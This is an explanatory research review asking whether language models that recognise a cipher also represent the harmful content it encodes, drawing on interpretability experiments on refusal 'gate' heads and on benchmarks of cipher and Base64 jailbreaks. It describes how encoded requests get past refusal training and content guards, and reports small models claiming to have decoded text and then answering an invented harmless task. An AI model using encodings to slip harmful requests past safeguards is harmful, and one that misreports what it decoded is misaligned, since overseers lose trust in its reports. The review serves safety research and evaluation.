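# Does recognising a cipher mean that a language model represents the harmful content it carries?

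## What is the difference between recognising a cipher and representing what it says?

A cipher is a rule for rewriting a text in other symbols so that anyone who knows the rule can recover the original. ROT13, for example, moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so "water the plants" becomes "jngre gur cynagf". Because the alphabet has twenty-six letters, applying ROT13 again restores the original. The training text of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, includes ciphers like this, and capable models can follow instructions written in them. Developers also train these models to refuse harmful requests, but a model that refuses a request in plain text does not always refuse it in cipher. Understanding an encoded request involves several achievements, including recognising the cipher and representing what the message says, and a model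 can manage some without the others, so it is too imprecise to say only that the model "understood" or "didn't understand" the request.

### Four steps from ciphertext to reply

Suppose a user sends a chatbot the line "jngre gur cynagf". The least the model can achieve is *format recognition*, which means detecting that the text is encoded and perhaps identifying the cipher. The middle word, "gur", is ROT13 for "the" and appears often in longer ROT13 passages. A model that has learned to associate "gur" with the name of the cipher can therefore output "this is ROT13" without decoding any other word. Similarly, people can recognise that a page is in Finnish without being able to read it.

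*Content reconstruction* means recovering the words themselves, either in the model's internal states or in its output. In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) tested this ability in five models from 2024. They gave each model one worked example per cipher and then asked it to decode passages, including harmless sentences such as "The sun rises in the east". On the Caesar cipher, which works like ROT13 with a different shift, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.99, GPT-4o-mini 0.66 and Mistral Large 0.07, where 1 is perfect recovery. These models are old and their scores are no guide to current ones, but the results show that a model can be shown how a cipher works and still recover little of the text.

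A model that recovers the words of an enciphered message may not represent what they ask for. A ten-line program can decode "jngre gur cynagf" as "water the plants" using a table of twenty-six letters, but nothing in the program corresponds to plants, to watering, or to the fact that the line is an instruction. A language model might in principle work the same way, converting the symbols without representing what they mean. We call this *formal processing*.

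Representing harm also belongs to this step, and individual words do not determine whether a request is harmful. "Kill the weeds" ("xvyy gur jrrqf") is a harmless request, although "kill" appears in many dangerous ones. A model has a *harm representation* only if some internal state encodes that a request is harmful, beyond encoding the words it contains.

Then the model has to act on what it has represented. With the plants, that means helping, but a model could recover the sentence, represent it as a harmless request about gardening and still decline because its training made it wary of anything encoded. With a harmful message, the more serious mistake is the opposite one, a *binding failure*, in which the model recovers the content but the content does not connect, or connects too late, to the state that the refusal mechanism reads. The question in its present form comes from the cipher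 experiment in *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), which starts from the general observation that models can represent sensitive content and yet respond to it in different ways.

### Why it matters which step fails

Language models learn to refuse requests late in training. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a large and varied collection of writing. They then train it on a narrower set of material, using judgements by people or other AI systems about which replies are better. This teaches it to answer harmless questions and refuse harmful requests, such as one for help with a burglary. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed that this safety training generalises less widely than the abilities the model learned earlier, so the model can follow harmful instructions in forms it never learned to refuse. They called this mismatched generalisation.

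The hypothesis gives a reason why refusal might fail on encoded text, but it doesn't identify which of the four steps fails, and the remedy depends on that. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) study content guards, which are separate classifiers that screen prompts for a chatbot. A guard that never represented the content of an encoded message has what they call a capability failure. More training on verdicts will not fix this, because the guard would still not represent the content it has to judge. It needs a way to read the message, such as a decoding step before the check. A guard that represented the content but still returned "safe" has a policy failure, which calls for more or better safety training. The usual statistic, the share of attacks that get through, does not distinguish between the two failures, so a developer who sees only that number cannot tell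 which fix is needed.

Recognising a cipher is easier to separate from representing its content in a guard than in a chatbot. A guard returns only a verdict, so it can miss the content of a message entirely without giving any sign. A chatbot that answers "jngre gur cynagf" with sensible advice about watering must have recovered the content somewhere. It is uncertain when it did so, and whether the part of the computation that produces refusals had access to the result.

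### What happens to a sentence inside a model

To tell these cases apart, researchers have to look at the computation between prompt and reply. A model first splits text into *tokens*, which may be whole words or fragments. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026) that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. Ciphertext tends to split into more tokens than English does, because strings like "cynagf" are rare. Maskey and colleagues found that Bacon's cipher, which replaces every letter with a group of five, increased the number of tokens almost eightfold.

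Each token becomes a long list of numbers, and a stack of *layers* revises that list step by step. The running state at one token position is the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal workings, write the revision as a sum, which in slightly simplified form is

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the state after layer ℓ, and the other two terms are what the layer's two components add to the state it received. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the state at each position separately, while attention moves information between positions. Attention consists of many *attention heads* working in parallel, each of which can move information from earlier tokens to later ones but never the reverse. In the plain sentence "water the plants", a head at "plants" can bring in information from "water",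 so the state there can carry information about watering plants. The state at "water" can't yet include anything about plants, because that word comes later.

The model produces one token per run and adds it to the text before running again. If it writes out the decoded message "water the plants" before replying, the plain English is available in every later run. Otherwise, it has to do all its decoding inside the layers.

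The *logit lens* turns a middle layer's state into words. At the last layer, the model multiplies its state by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an earlier layer. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, which uses a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the layer 20 state at "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. If the logit lens ranked "plants" above the fragments of "cynagf", that would be a sign of content reconstruction. Not finding "plants" would be weaker evidence against it, since middle layers can hold information in a form that the final matrix does not decode.

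A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal states to predict some property of the input. For example, a researcher could take a few hundred sentences, half of them about plants, and record the model's state at the end of each. The researcher then fits a weighted sum of the numbers in that state so that it is high for plants and low for everything else. If the sum also sorts sentences that weren't used in the fitting, the states contain the information in an easily accessible form.

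Unlike the logit lens and the probe, *activation patching* changes the model's computation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the technique, also called "interchange intervention", as overwriting some of the internal states in one run with states saved from a run on a different input, then observing the output. For example, the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" normally produces "Rome". When Lincroft and colleagues copy in the layer-20 state at "Tower" from the Eiffel Tower prompt, the model produces "Paris" instead, so that state held information the model went on to use. A cipher version could insert a state from a run on "jngre gur cynagf" ("water the plants") into a run on "cnvag gur jnyy" ("paint the wall") and check whether the reply mentions watering cans instead of brushes.

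### What "represent" should mean

In machine learning, "representation" often just means an internal state. In that sense, a model represents everything typed into it, and the question about ciphers becomes trivial. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses a stronger sense from the philosophy of cognitive science, in which what a system represents is supposed to help explain what it does. Harding sets out three criteria for a system to represent a property of its input. Its internal states must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for a state to misrepresent the property.

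Let the property be whether an encoded message is about plants. A single sentence cannot show that the *information* criterion holds, because one state on its own carries no information: there has to be a pattern across many inputs. So the test needs a collection of ROT13 sentences, some about plants and some not. Information is then the drop in uncertainty that comes from looking at the state:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

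H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property Z before the state h is known, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If Z is whether a sentence concerns plants, and half the sentences do, H(Z) is one bit. The remaining uncertainty cannot be larger than a probe's average loss on new sentences, so if that loss is 0.2 bits, the states carry at least 0.8 bits of information about Z. A successful probe is therefore good evidence that the states carry information about the property.

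A probe's success in extracting information from a model is no evidence that the model uses that information. The researcher adds the probe from outside, and the model's later layers may never extract what the probe does. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) states as a formal proposition that there are systems in which a readout recovers a property from the internal state, but changing that property makes no difference to the output. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink in stock at the factory that printed it. Nobody uses that information to get around, so the map does not represent the ink.

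Ciphers make the information criterion especially easy to meet. ROT13 is reversible, so the ciphertext contains all the information in the English sentence, and so do the states in the model's first layer, taken together. A probe trained on enough ROT13 could learn to associate "cynagf" with plants from its spelling alone, even if the model hadn't decoded anything.

To test *use*, Harding asks the researcher to remove the information about plants from the state, until no plausible probe can detect it, and leave the other information alone. If the model was using that information, its output should get worse in a way that fits the property. A later version of Harding's paper illustrates this with a model that has to continue "the man with the children". Removing the information about singular and plural should take the model from near-certainty about "is" to an even split between "is" and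 "are". A jump from "is" to "was" would also make the output worse, but would suggest that the intervention had damaged something else. With the ROT13 line, the model should become unsure whether the message concerns plants or, say, horses, but still treat it as an instruction in ROT13. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a second copy of the information elsewhere in the model may sustain the behaviour.

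*Misrepresentation* concerns errors. In ROT13, "planets" is "cynargf", one letter longer than "cynagf" ("plants"). A model might answer the gardening line with remarks about astronomy. Its state may have carried information about the topic but had the wrong value. Harding's test is to push the state towards the true value, again leaving everything else alone, and see whether the reply improves in the expected way. If it does, the model misrepresented the message. If the model's states carry no information about the topic, it has no representation to correct, and its remarks about astronomy were a guess.

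Not everyone requires that a representation can be wrong. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls this criterion redundant for its own purposes. Yetman leaves it out of four conditions that are together sufficient for representation: the state carries information, the system can exploit it, exploiting it enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares concepts of representation across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, links error to use, since a state can be wrong only relative to some task or to a format that the rest of the system can draw on. For ciphers, use is the most important criterion in any case, and Harding defines it relative to a task.

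A language model could represent the content of an encoded request and use it to answer, but not to decide whether to refuse. *Use and usability* describes the equivalent in a brain, where information that stays in one area, or reaches another too slowly, does not affect what the organism does. *Represented but misread* (2026) similarly distinguishes between a language model encoding a property in its internal state and reading that state out into an answer. It cites earlier work in which probes of a model's internal states identified whether a statement was true more reliably than the model's own answers did.

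A binding failure is a gap of this kind in which the model uses the decoded content to answer but not to decide whether to refuse. To demonstrate one, a researcher would have to change the model's state for the decoded content and show that its answers change but its decision to refuse does not. Under formal processing, this experiment cannot be run, because the model has no state about plants or harm that either task could use.

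## Which experiment raised the question, and what did it find?

Binding failure and formal processing are rival explanations of the results of one experiment. Frank gave three small language models politically sensitive or harmful prompts written in a cipher, and found that the internal signal that normally leads to refusal had largely disappeared. The models mostly treated the cipher as a puzzle to solve. The experiment takes up a few pages of *How Alignment Routes*, which is mainly about how models refuse plain-text requests, and its results make sense only in light of that account.

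### From detection to refusal

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026), a companion study of political censorship in nine models, divides the path from prompt to reply into three stages. The model detects a concept, routes it to a policy such as refusing, and generates text. *How Alignment Routes* looks for the components that do the routing.

Detection is measured by a score. The researcher averages the model's states at some layer over many sensitive prompts, does the same for similar harmless ones, and subtracts. The difference is a direction d, and the score of a new prompt x is how far its state h(x) lies along that direction. Up to a scaling factor:

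d = mean h(sensitive) − mean h(control)

s(x) = d · h(x)

A high score means the state resembles those of sensitive prompts in this one respect. Zero has no special meaning on this scale, and harmless prompts can score well above it.

An attention head in the middle layers, the *gate*, then responds to what the model has detected. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B it is head 17 of layer 17. The gate adds a signal to the residual stream, and heads in later layers, the *amplifiers*, strengthen it. An early version of the paper compares the gate to a thermostat, which controls the heating but produces no heat itself. The gate's contribution ranks second among all heads one layer later, but by the output it ranks below the top twenty and directly supplies less than 1% of the final effect. A search for the heads that contribute most to the output would therefore miss the gate.

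Frank found the gate by activation patching, which the paper calls interchange, on pairs of prompts. Each pair has a sensitive prompt and a harmless control with a similar structure. To measure a head's *necessity*, Frank ran the model on the sensitive prompt, replaced that head's state at the last token with its state from the control, and recorded how far the refusal signal fell. *Sufficiency* is how far the signal rises in the control run when the head's state comes from the sensitive prompt. A gate should score on both measures, and an amplifier mainly on necessity.

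The gate's effect is real but small. Silencing it removes 1.1% of the gap between sensitive and control prompts in Qwen, 3.4% in Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and 8.4% in Google's Gemma-2-2B. In Qwen, randomly reshuffling the data almost never produced an effect as large (p < 0.001). Silencing the gate also weakened most of the later heads tested in all three models. But most of the difference between a sensitive prompt and its control doesn't pass through this head alone, and the current abstract describes the gate as "an upstream trigger, not a self-contained refusal mechanism". Screens of nine more models, with up to 72 billion parameters, found candidates for similar heads, but the cipher experiment covers only Qwen, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B.

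### The prompts and the cipher

Each model received 120 pairs of prompts. Qwen's pairs contained politically sensitive questions on fifteen Chinese topics, eight per topic. One question is what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989, and its control is the same question about the Berlin Wall. Only Phi and Gemma received harmful requests. Of those 120 requests, 88 come from HarmBench, a public collection for testing refusals, and Frank added 32 written by hand. An early version of the paper pairs a request about stealing a car with "How can I replace a car's ignition switch myself?"

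Qwen's score therefore measures political sensitivity. A question about Tiananmen Square isn't a request for help with anything harmful, so if Qwen fails to detect it in cipher, that isn't direct evidence about how models represent harm. Qwen also answers most of these questions in plain text. A panel of three AI judges classed all eight Tiananmen replies as refusals, one of the eight about Falun Gong, and none on the other thirteen topics, for a total of 9 in 120. Because Qwen refuses so few of the plain-text questions, the experiment can show a change in its internal signals but hardly any change in its behaviour. Phi, by contrast, refused 99.2% of its harmful prompts in plain text, according to an earlier version of the paper.

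The cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with a fixed other letter, and the prompt explained this rule to the model. This made the format easy to recognise, since the model did not have to work out that the text was encoded. When given enciphered text, the models mostly tried to decode it. Frank reports what kind of reply each model gave, but gives no score for how accurately it decoded the text.

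That omission matters because these models are small. Qwen has 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), Phi has 3.8 billion and Gemma has 2 billion. Mistral Large is many times larger, yet it recovered almost nothing of a Caesar cipher in the test by Maskey and colleagues. Some of the models in the gate experiment may have begun decoding with great confidence but got most of the words wrong.

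### What happened to the detection scores

In all three models the cipher cut the detection score by about two thirds or more.

| | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-mini | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | politically sensitive | harmful | harmful |
| Layer of the gate | 17 | 13 | 13 |
| Layer where the score was taken | 35 | 16 | 14 |
| Score in plain text | 142.3 | 37.1 | 97.6 |
| Score in cipher | 48.5 | 4.3 | 28.9 |
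| Fall in the score | 66% | 88% | 70% |
| Fall in the gate's necessity | 70% | 99% | 99% |
| Fall in the gate's sufficiency | 35% | 86% | 86% |

These falls can't be read as the share of the content that the model failed to pick up, because in Qwen the cipher moved the score about three times as far as the political content did. The matched controls, which are harmless questions in plain English, average 110.5 at the same layer. Political content raises the score by about 32 points, to 142.3, and the cipher then lowers it by about 94, leaving it far below the score for a question about the Berlin Wall. It would be implausible to conclude that an encoded question about Tiananmen Square is less sensitive than that one. A likelier explanation is that ciphertext puts the model in a state unlike any of the plain-text states that defined the direction, so the score mixes the loss of content with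 the effects of being encoded.

Separating the two would take a harmless prompt in the same cipher. The conditions Frank reports are sensitive prompts in plain text, sensitive prompts in cipher, and matched controls in plain text. For Qwen, that leaves one cell empty:

| Qwen3-8B, layer 35 | Plain text | Cipher |
|---|---|---|
| Politically sensitive | 142.3 | 48.5 |
| Matched control | 110.5 | not reported |

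If encoded questions about the Berlin Wall also scored about 48, the score would not depend on what the encoded questions were about, whereas a score of 20 would mean that it reflected some of their content. The same condition is missing for Phi and Gemma, where it matters more because their prompts were harmful.

The scores in the table come from the layer where each model's detection signal peaks. In every model that layer comes after the gate, so the scores do not directly describe the gate's input. The layer-by-layer measurements are more useful for that. In a pilot with the eight Tiananmen questions, the cipher prompts scored 5.1 at Qwen's gate layer and the controls scored 7.3. In the larger experiment, the encoded prompts also stayed close to the harmless ones at the gate layer. On this measure, then, the encoded prompts did not register as sensitive at the point where the gate acts.

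In Phi, the score for encoded harmful prompts rose above the score for the harmless controls at layers 24 to 29, well past the gate at layer 13. This is the paper's best evidence that a model recovers harmful content too late for the gate to use it. But the controls were in plain text, so the prompts again differed in both harmfulness and encoding. The late layers might have been responding to the harmful request or to something about working through a cipher, and an encoded harmless prompt might have produced the same rise.

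Qwen shows no such crossing. Its encoded prompts scored below the controls even at the peak layer, layer 35, which is also the model's last. In the pilot, the cipher score rose from 5.1 at the gate to 47.6 at layer 35, which is 29% of the plain-text score of 163.8. This score rises with depth whatever the prompt, so the increase alone is not evidence of partial decoding. The harmless controls scored 7.3 at the gate in the pilot and averaged 110.5 at layer 35 in the larger set.

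Another comparison from the Qwen experiments shows that the low score under cipher does not establish that the content was absent. As a check on the direction, Frank shifted the model's internal state on plain-text prompts by set amounts and recorded the score and the kind of reply. Two of the shifts gave scores of 62.6 and 34.3, on either side of the 47.6 that the cipher produced. The plain-text replies at strong settings were direct answers about the historical event, while the cipher replies were attempts at a puzzle. A model that correctly answers a question about 1989 has clearly recovered what the question was about, so the content can be present when the score is low.

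The pilot also tried two other encodings. Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols, brought the score at layer 35 down to 41. A cipher that swaps Chinese characters for similar-looking ones left it between 92 and 108. An early version of the paper attributes the higher scores to characters the cipher did not replace, which the model could still read. If so, those scores reflect the remaining plain text and are not evidence that the model decoded the cipher. The pilot used only eight prompts, all on one subject, and the current version of the paper does not generalise from them to other kinds of encoding.

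### What happened to the gate

The cipher had a more pronounced effect in the interchange tests, which measure what the gate's state does, than on the scores. In Phi and Gemma, replacing the gate's state under cipher with its state from the control made almost no difference, so necessity fell by 99%. In Qwen, it fell by 70%.

Swapping one state for another changes nothing if both have the same effect on the rest of the model. In Phi and Gemma, the gate's state on an encoded harmful request therefore had the same effect on the later layers as its state on a harmless question in plain English. This result is stronger than the detection scores because it doesn't depend on a direction that the researcher chose in advance, but it covers only one head at one token. The test would give the same result if the model represented the harmful content somewhere that the gate does not read.

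Frank averaged the sizes of the changes and ignored their signs, so that positive and negative changes across a varied set of prompts would not cancel out. A 99% fall still means that the swap did little in either direction. Qwen's result is harder to interpret, because sufficiency fell by only 35%. Its gate state under cipher kept about two thirds of its former effect when inserted into a control run, but this measure counts a push in an odd direction as much as a push towards refusal.

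In Phi, the cipher cut the gate's direct contribution to the output scores that separate answering from refusing by 78%, from 0.74 to 0.16. The strongest amplifier, a head in layer 16, lost only 26%, and one head in layer 29 kept its contribution. So the cipher weakened the start of the process much more than the later parts. In Qwen, the strongest amplifier's contribution went from 0.168 to −0.093, while the gate's direct contribution was tiny in both conditions, as one would expect of a trigger.

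An earlier version of the paper used the same contrast to look for more of the circuit. It compared each head's contribution in plain text with its contribution in cipher and labelled 47 of Phi's 768 heads "content-dependent". The label referred only to the result of this comparison and was not a claim that the heads respond to meaning. It may still overstate the result, because the contrast changes the encoding and keeps the underlying request the same. "Encoding-dependent" would describe the 47 heads equally well.

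Frank also applied the logit lens to Qwen, searching its layers for words that typically open a refusal. With plain-text prompts, these words first appeared at layer 24, for 7% of prompts, and the figure reached 17% in the last two layers. Under cipher, it never passed 2%. This agrees with the other measurements, though the plain-text figures were also low because Qwen refuses so few of the questions. Frank searched for refusal words, so we can't tell from this result whether the decoded words of the question ever appeared.

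### Putting the plain-text state back

If the gate receives no usable signal under cipher, supplying one should show whether the rest of the mechanism still works. Frank saved the gate's state from a run on the plain-text prompt and inserted it into the run on the same prompt in cipher, at the last token before the reply. An automated classifier labelled 58 of Phi's 120 replies as refusals with this insertion, and none without it.

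Restoring one head produced refusals in 58 cases, nearly half the total. In those cases, the later layers could still turn a trigger into a refusal while the model was processing ciphertext, so the failure occurred at the gate or before it. These refusals are evidence against the idea that ciphertext disrupts the whole computation, and refusal along with it. In the other cases, restoring one head was not enough, which is unsurprising because so many heads respond differently under cipher.

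The test cannot show whether Phi had decoded the request. The inserted state comes from a run in which the request was in plain English, so the insertion supplies the information that Phi may or may not have decoded. Phi could therefore refuse after the insertion whether it had decoded every word of the ciphertext or none of it. The test also leaves unclear how much of the effect depends on the original prompt being harmful, because it compares the result with the cipher alone and not with the result of inserting a gate state from a harmless plain-text prompt.

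The count of 58 refusals is also uncertain, because no human checked those labels. The classifier is conservative, and it marked only 9 of Qwen's 120 plain-text replies as refusals, while one human rater marked 22 and another marked 44. Both raters also marked those nine as refusals, but they evidently disagreed with each other about when an evasive answer counts as a refusal.

In Qwen, the insertion restored refusal for 0 of 120 prompts, whether it covered the gate alone or groups of three, six or ten heads. For 111 of those prompts, the classifier had found no refusal in plain text either, so there was nothing to restore, and the contrast with Phi rests on the other nine. The intervention also changed only attention heads at a single token and left the model's MLPs unchanged. In an earlier version of the paper, Frank reported a zero from just eight Qwen prompts and considered it consistent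 with a mechanism spread across many heads. In the current version, Frank calls the new result a "narrow automated null" and does not count it for or against that idea.

A different test acted before the gate. It added the detection direction to the model's state on encoded prompts, which raises the score directly, instead of copying the gate's own state. The kind of reply did not change. If a high score were enough to trigger the gate, refusals should have appeared, so the null result fits the view that the cipher leaves the model without a state the gate can read. The test was limited, however, because it used strengths of only 10 and 20. The corresponding tests on plain text went up to 50, where some topics reached refusal rates of 75%. The paper also acknowledges that the model could hold relevant information outside the one direction the test changed.

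### Two readings of the same numbers

The paper's account of these results has become more cautious. In the first version, from April 2026, Frank concluded from the score of 47.6 in Qwen's last layer that the model "begins to reconstruct the harmful concept at depth", too late for the gate to act, which would be a binding failure. (The "harmful concept" was a politically sensitive one.) The abstract on the site of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, is already less definite. In it, Frank says that an encoding that defeats detection gets past the policy "regardless of whether deeper layers reconstruct the content".

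The current version keeps the 47.6 figure but drops the conclusion. It says the evidence fits both failed semantic binding and correlates of formal processing, and adds of the signal in the later layers: "Whether that later signal reflects semantic reconstruction remains unresolved." The revision is right because Qwen's controls show that the figure never supported the stronger claim, and the rise in Phi, which supports it better, still lacks a comparison with harmless ciphertext.

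The paper does not define "semantic binding". It could mean the link between a symbol and its meaning, as when a model connects "cynagf" with plants, or the link between recovered content and the part of the model that determines whether it refuses. In the first sense, binding failure would be almost the same as formal processing, because a model that never connects the symbols with their meanings is already processing them formally. The two are competing explanations only in the second sense. The paper seems to use the phrase in that sense, since a revision between the first version and the current one contrasts binding failure with a process that yields no "harmful-intent representations the safety circuit would read". We use *binding failure* only in the second sense.

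The difference between the two readings is easier to see in a harmless case. Suppose a model has learned to refuse requests about gardening, with a gate at layer 13, and it receives "water the plants" in cipher. On the binding-failure reading, the state at layer 24 carries the information that someone wants plants watered, but that is too late to affect the gate. On the formal-processing reading, the model is matching letters to letters and represents nothing about plants at any layer. The gardening score may still rise at layer 24, perhaps because the state reflects a list of steps to follow, which gardening requests often ask for. On either reading, the gate doesn't trigger a refusal and the model starts on the puzzle, and copying in the gate state from the plain-text request could make it refuse.

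Frank cites earlier work which found that models encode harmfulness separately from refusal. This separation makes a binding failure possible in principle, but the earlier work studied requests that the models could read.

The binding-failure reading also has a problem with timing. The gate acts before the later layers only within a single forward pass. If Phi wrote out a harmful request in plain English while decoding it, the gate could respond to that English in every later pass. Frank found that the signal at the last token of the prompt closely matched the signal at the first token of the reply in 24 plain-text pairs, but this check did not cover later tokens, where the decoded words would appear. If Phi reconstructs the request only in its later layers, that can explain why the reply begins without a refusal, but not why the classifier found no refusals in Phi's 120 replies to encoded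 prompts. Phi may have decoded too badly to produce anything the gate could recognise, which would favour formal processing, or the replies may have ended before the decoding did. Phi may also have decoded the request correctly and carried on with the puzzle it had started.

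## Can a model announce that it has decoded a message without having read it?

Frank recorded what kind of reply each model gave to ciphertext, but not whether the decoding was right. Some replies only look like successful decodings. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, Maddula (2026) gave five small models harmful requests in Base64. The models frequently announced that they had decoded the text, then carried out an unrelated, harmless task. Mistral 7B answered a request about ransomware with the opening lines of *Hamlet*, and one about breaking into a Wi-Fi network with instructions for folding a paper aeroplane. Gemma 3 4B answered a request about making chemicals with plans for a pineapple-themed birthday party. Maddula calls this *hallucinated benignity*, because the model makes up a harmless message and responds to that.

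### What happened to the harmful answers

Maddula started with 300 harmful requests in plain English and rewrote each in six other forms, including Base64, text with added emojis, and leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits. Five open models with between 3 and 9 billion parameters answered each of the 2,100 prompts once, giving 10,500 responses, or 1,500 for each form.

Each response received one of four labels, usually from a much larger model acting as judge. *Harmful compliance* means the model understood the request and gave usable help, while a *safe response* means it understood the request but gave none. *Comprehension failure* covers answers to a different task, answers that treat the request as harmless, and statements that the text is unreadable. *Indeterminate* responses are empty or too garbled to classify.

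The last column of the table covers the 343 cases in which a model gave harmful help in plain text. It shows the label for the same model and request in Base64.

| Label | Plain text | Base64 | Base64, for the 343 harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 343 (22.87%) | 2 (0.13%) | 0 |
| Safe response | 1,153 (76.87%) | 494 (32.93%) | 34 |
| Comprehension failure | 4 (0.27%) | 984 (65.60%) | 299 |
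| Indeterminate | 0 | 20 (1.33%) | 10 |

When the requests were encoded in Base64, 299 of the 343 harmful answers turned into comprehension failures and only 34 into safe responses. A developer who counted only harmful answers would miss this and conclude that Base64 made these models almost perfectly safe. Mistral 7B gave 273 of the 343 harmful answers. It gave harmful help with 91% of the plain requests and failed to understand 97% of the Base64 ones. It gave fewer harmful answers because it could no longer tell what the user wanted, not because it had become more cautious, and it would presumably have failed on harmless Base64 requests too.

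Counting refusals instead of harmful answers doesn't solve the problem, because a yes-or-no score can't show that the model misread the message, as it did in the *Hamlet* reply. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) uses GPT-4o-mini as a judge and instructs it to count unrelated content as a refusal. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) uses the same judge model, but an irrelevant answer counts as a refusal only if it clearly declines. The *Hamlet* reply would therefore count as safe in the first study and as a failure to refuse in the second.

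Incapacity can be mistaken for safety in settings without ciphers too. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested AI agents that operate phones. When the researchers removed the screenshots from 200 cases, unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, but the share of cases in which the agents did nothing useful rose from 35.3% to 77.0%.

### How reliable the labels are

Maddula's four labels are more informative than a refusal score, but it is hard to tell a safe response from a comprehension failure. A human annotator agreed with the automated label on 93 of 100 randomly chosen responses. But on Base64, leetspeak and a mixed form, the annotator confirmed only 19 of 29 comprehension failures and called six of the other ten safe responses. The 65.6% figure may therefore be too high.

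Automated judges can also misread encoded text. *PrivacyEvalClaw* (Nakka, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluator that misinterpreted an encoded reply, for which an ordinary decoding program gave a different result. Maddula reduced this risk by showing the judge each request in plain English alongside the encoded version.

The number of safe responses probably overstates how often the models understood the request. The definition of a safe response requires understanding, but Maddula counted every short refusal as safe, and a model can say "I can't help with that" without having read the request. Llama 3.1 8B contributed at least 217 of the 494 safe responses to Base64. Yet *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) excluded Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from a Base64 test because it could not decode the text. If Maddula's copy of the model was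 no better at decoding, it had not read the request in most of those 217 cases.

The study also has no harmless prompts in the same encodings, so it cannot show whether the models have difficulty with Base64 in general or only with harmful requests. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) measured how well four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters decoded both kinds of text. In fifteen of sixteen combinations of model and encoding, the scores for harmful and harmless text differed by no more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. This makes a general difficulty more likely, although the encodings those models could read used altered letter shapes and were much easier than Base64.

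Other limits come from how Maddula ran the models. All the recorded versions were compressed copies, which may decode less well than the originals. Three of the five models were told to answer in at most 75 words, and many replies from Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B broke off before the end. A sixth model, GPT-OSS 20B, returned nothing for the 300 Base64 prompts, so a count of harmful answers would have given it a perfect score on them. Maddula traced the empty replies to the generation settings and left the model out of the main results.

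### Why a failed decoding can be fluent

A model that cannot read a ciphertext still produces probable text. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) showed this with GPT-4 and a cipher that moves each letter two places along the alphabet. One failed decoding began with "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". Others contained words from the instructions, such as "decryption" where the original sentence had "decision". When the model can get little information from the ciphertext, its output depends more on which sentences are common and on recent words in the prompt.

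This would also explain the announcements in Maddula's study. Each Base64 message came with a wrapper that called for decoding, so a claim of success was a likely opening whether or not the model had decoded the message. The announcement isn't good evidence that the model recognised the format either, because the wrapper had already indicated that the text was encoded.

Models can give the same made-up answer many times. Morales, Pastrana and Tapiador (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation*, asked five models from 2024 and 2025 to find an internet address hidden in computer programs. The models almost always failed when the address was encrypted, even though the program contained the key. One wrong address, from a range reserved for private networks, appeared 206 times, mostly in Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers, while no other wrong answer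 appeared more than four times.

Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, made a more direct comparison between recognising a cipher and reading it. They asked models to decrypt texts encrypted by nine methods and to name the method used. When its prompt included one worked example per method, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.46 out of 1 for naming the method but reproduced only 1% of the texts exactly. Some gap was unavoidable, because the nine methods included AES, a modern form of encryption that is unreadable without the key. But Gemini also decoded only 4% of the Caesar cipher texts exactly.

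Many of the decodings in that benchmark were partly right. Gemini turned "Success is the sum of small efforts" into "uvwxyz is the sum of small efforts". It also replaced "CRISPR-Cas9" with "blue box9" in a sentence about how the technique had revolutionised genetic engineering. Both outputs closely resemble the original but lack the word that identifies the subject. In a harmful request, the missing word could be the one that makes it harmful. Zhang and colleagues observed that standard phrasing can raise the letter-by-letter similarity to 0.9 even when the harmful part is absent, so their test for inexact decodings also requires the important words to match.

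Even a correct decoding may be partly guesswork. In *CipherBank*, Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) noticed that models often replaced words with synonyms, which letter-by-letter decoding would not produce. They inferred that the models decoded part of a text and filled in the rest from context. To test this, they added noise to the 40 most predictable texts, which made missing words harder to guess. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 59% to 25%, and o1-mini's from 24% to 6%.

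### Recovering a task from Toki Pona and from a Caesar cipher

Larger models can often read simple ciphers, so a low rate of harmful answers from them may reflect real refusals. In *Same Outcome, Different Evidence*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish such refusals from failures to understand. They gave six models 105 harmful tasks in plain English and in six other forms, including a Caesar cipher and Toki Pona, a constructed language that compresses meaning into short, vague phrases.

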